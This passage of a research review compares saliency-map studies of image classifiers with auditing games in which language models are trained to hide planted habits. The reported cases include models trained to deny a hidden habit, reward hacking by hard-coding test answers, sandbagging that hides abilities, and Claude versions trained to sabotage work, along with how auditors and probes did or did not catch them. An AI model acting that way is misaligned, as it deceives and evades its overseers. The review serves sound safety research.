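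The maps were less useful for the other bugs. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the map for a mislabeled picture looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). When the upper layers had random weights, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and related methods again hardly changed. The last bug was giving a network a kind of picture it wasn't trained on. For an item of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits looked alike (0.70), although their pixel rankings were uncorrelated.

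In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the model that relied on backgrounds got a median of 2 and a sound model got 4. With integrated gradients, both got 3. Most people noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could judge dog breeds themselves, which most people could not do with X-rays.

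### A false cue that nobody mentions

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a fault that the user does not already suspect, whereas the testers in 2020 saw maps for a fault that was in plain view. The researchers planted one of three cues in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and as sound if it did so for less than 10%.

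About 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Some were told about possible false cues and others were not. They saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, the results of a concept method called TCAV, or only the predictions. TCAV needs example images of a concept, such as stripes, from which it finds a direction v in the network's activations. The concept's score for a class is the share of the class's images for which

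v · ∇S > 0

where S is the class score and ∇S its gradient with respect to the activations. A high share means that more of the concept would raise the class score. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
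| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation method worked for people who had not been warned about false cues, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. They count a method as working only if people clearly rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they seem to have made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty one. But a rating of 3 would not stop a release. The warning alone did not help either, since people who were warned but saw no explanation still gave the faulty model a 4.

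### Why a suspicion helps so much

A saliency map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one. If 1% of the test images have the tag, someone who inspects 20 maps at random has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can choose images that have it, or add it to an image and see whether the prediction changes.

Even a highlighted tag is hard to interpret. The next table shows the structural similarity of maps for the hand X-rays. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

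| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and ideal map, with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model and ideal map, with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound model, without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag as fairly important even when the model did not use it. For the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the faulty model's were (0.71). A person who looks for anything suspicious will therefore raise many false alarms. If each of 200 harmless details had a 5% chance of looking important, about ten would appear alongside the real fault. A person who tests a single suspected cue has far fewer chances to be misled.

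TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can only test concepts that the user supplies. Faulty and sound models had similar scores on the other concepts, such as clinical features of the bones. The blurred background was hard to detect with TCAV or saliency maps even when the user knew about it, perhaps because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not that the evidence is blur.

In the last row of the table, three of the four methods have similarities below 0.4, which is weak on the study's own scale. These methods therefore gave visibly different maps for faulty and sound models even on images without the tag, which is somewhat encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal an unknown cue, and concludes that some may be effective. However, a developer with only one model has no sound copy to compare it with, and a difference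 between two maps does not show which model is faulty.

### Hidden habits in language models

The closest experiments on language models are auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward (recounted in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

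People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic's researchers had AI agents repeat it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data succeeded in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many raised the rate to 42%. The paper calls the interpretability tools and the training data search "key" to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. This is good evidence that internal explanations can lead someone to a fault they didn't already suspect. But it comes from one planted objective, and the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

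AuditBench is broader, with 14 habits planted in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and praising only researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each habit with either example conversations or documents describing the habit, then trained the model not to admit it, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave 56 models. They report that before this second step, the models trained on documents admitted their habit in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

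The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always question the model, usually had one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the habit. Each setup had 16 runs per model. The table shows some of the results.

| Added to ordinary questioning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
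| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper was a second language model that supplied many varied prompts. Without it, the last three tools did no better than ordinary questioning. These three tools only make the model produce more revealing text and don't explain anything.

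Tools that read or change the model's activations did less well. The five tools were sparse autoencoders; two kinds of steering; the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next words; and activation oracles, language models that describe activations in words. After mild training against confessing, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models trained on conversations. After stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

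Whether a tool helps can also depend on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. All three of its internal tools helped an agent find a bias about race, but steering made a bias about age harder to find.

### Evidence found but not used

One habit in AuditBench was skepticism about laws to regulate AI. For one version of the model with this habit, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by questioning alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the habit showed. So features from a sparse autoencoder can be useful leads, even though they can also look meaningful in a random network. Activation oracles led the agent to the habit in 14 of 16 runs, but two of the tools with a helper did so in 15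 each.

In other cases, agents had the evidence but missed it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers expected in the tests. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more cheerful during a conversation. The summaries of test conversations described exactly this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

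A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Agents also neglected tools that required initiative. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, they never used it.

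Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It resembles the 2020 result, in which people saw maps that highlighted the wrong part of the picture and still did not firmly reject the model. In both cases, the investigators had the evidence but did not know which part of it mattered. *AuditBench* did not test the obvious remedy of telling some agents what kind of habit to expect. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the auditor did receive such information. One model there refused to tell a user the user's gender, but its activations pointed strongly to "female". An auditor who already knows that the secret is a gender can notice this more easily.

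### When the model's own reasons are false

Asking a model for its reasons can work well if the reasons are true, which makes it hard to tell what a tool adds. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct to follow hidden rules. Each model answered yes or no to cases with ten named fields, such as a car's year, color and horsepower, and its rule used one to four of those fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason with their answers, a third to give a false reason based on other fields, and a third to give no reason. An agent saw ten cases with a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other cases.

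RelP in the table refines gradient attribution by using different rules to pass credit back through the layers. Circuit tracing follows how internal features influence one another. The last row comes from a simple program that found decision trees consistent with the ten cases and combined their predictions by vote.

| Added to the ten cases | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
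| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote of decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The models' true reasons helped more than any tool, and their false ones did slight harm. Gradient methods added about 3 to 6 points whether or not the reasons could be trusted. When there were only three cases to learn from, RelP's advantage grew to about 10 points if the models gave no reasons or false ones. The newer tools added no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference to how strongly each tool's scores depended on whether a field belonged to the hidden rule. This accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient's, but at most about 2% in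 those of the sparse autoencoders and the logit lens.

This is the strongest result in favor of a classic attribution method, and it was obtained without any hint about the rule's content. But the voting program, which used the fact that the rule was a decision tree, did about as well as the gradient without looking inside the model. Knowing what kind of rule to look for was therefore about as useful as the explanation, although RelP was still better at identifying which fields mattered. The models are also effectively classifiers, since they do little more than choose between two labels, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found the size of the gradient a much poorer guide to an instruction-tuned Gemma.

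### Audits with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had a planted habit, and the agent was not penalized for wrong guesses. A real auditor also has to recognize when a model is sound. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team examined five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The other three hid nothing but had odd habits meant to mislead the team. The team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly judged that all three of these models were hiding abilities. Once it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Probes trained to detect deception correctly flagged one of the two models that hid abilities. But as with the hospital tag, they also reacted to harmless features, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

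An audit that used no internal tools did better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic without trying to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, these three and two innocent ones. A researcher with two hours to read the results identified all five correctly, while the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent's notes on single conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages hid this evidence because the innocent models also behaved oddly. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

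### How comparable are the old and new experiments?

The investigators of language models had several advantages over the people who rated dog classifiers. They were experts or AI agents, they could ask follow-up questions, and some could search the training data or read the model's activations. They also knew there was probably a fault to find, while the people in the 2022 study who were not told about false cues had no particular reason to look for one. But the language models had usually been trained to hide their faults, which an image classifier can't do.

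The finding that explanations can miss a hidden fault holds in a changed form for instruction-tuned models. Internal tools sometimes lead an investigator to a habit nobody had suspected, but they usually help less than asking better questions, and investigators often overlook the evidence. None of these games compared informed with uninformed investigators, so they did not test whether a warning would help as much as it did with TCAV. The results for agents may not apply to people. Anthropic's researchers note that their agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools.

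Researchers planted the faults in both the old and new experiments, so neither set shows how well explanations reveal faults that arise by themselves. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow habit may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses such traces by comparing the suspect model with a reference model. Both of its methods did much better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models, but one barely helped on models trained on conversations.

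### Explanations in real work

Natural faults turn up in practice. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that predicted hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. They also mention the best-known success of LIME, which showed that a classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Whether such successes are common is disputed. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations "rarely influence" real workflows, and that researchers keep inventing methods without saying who should use them for what. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study. In a check of 25 of its answers, 88% matched the team's own.

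They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow, 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. But 15 said that the explanations had helped significantly and another 11 said moderately, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations rarely matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Both points are fair, but they weaken the survey as evidence for either side.

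Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4 before its release is a clearer case of practical use. Anthropic reports that the agent with interpretability tools found notable behaviors in real models. However, the findings described in detail in the published assessment came from a different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with the model.
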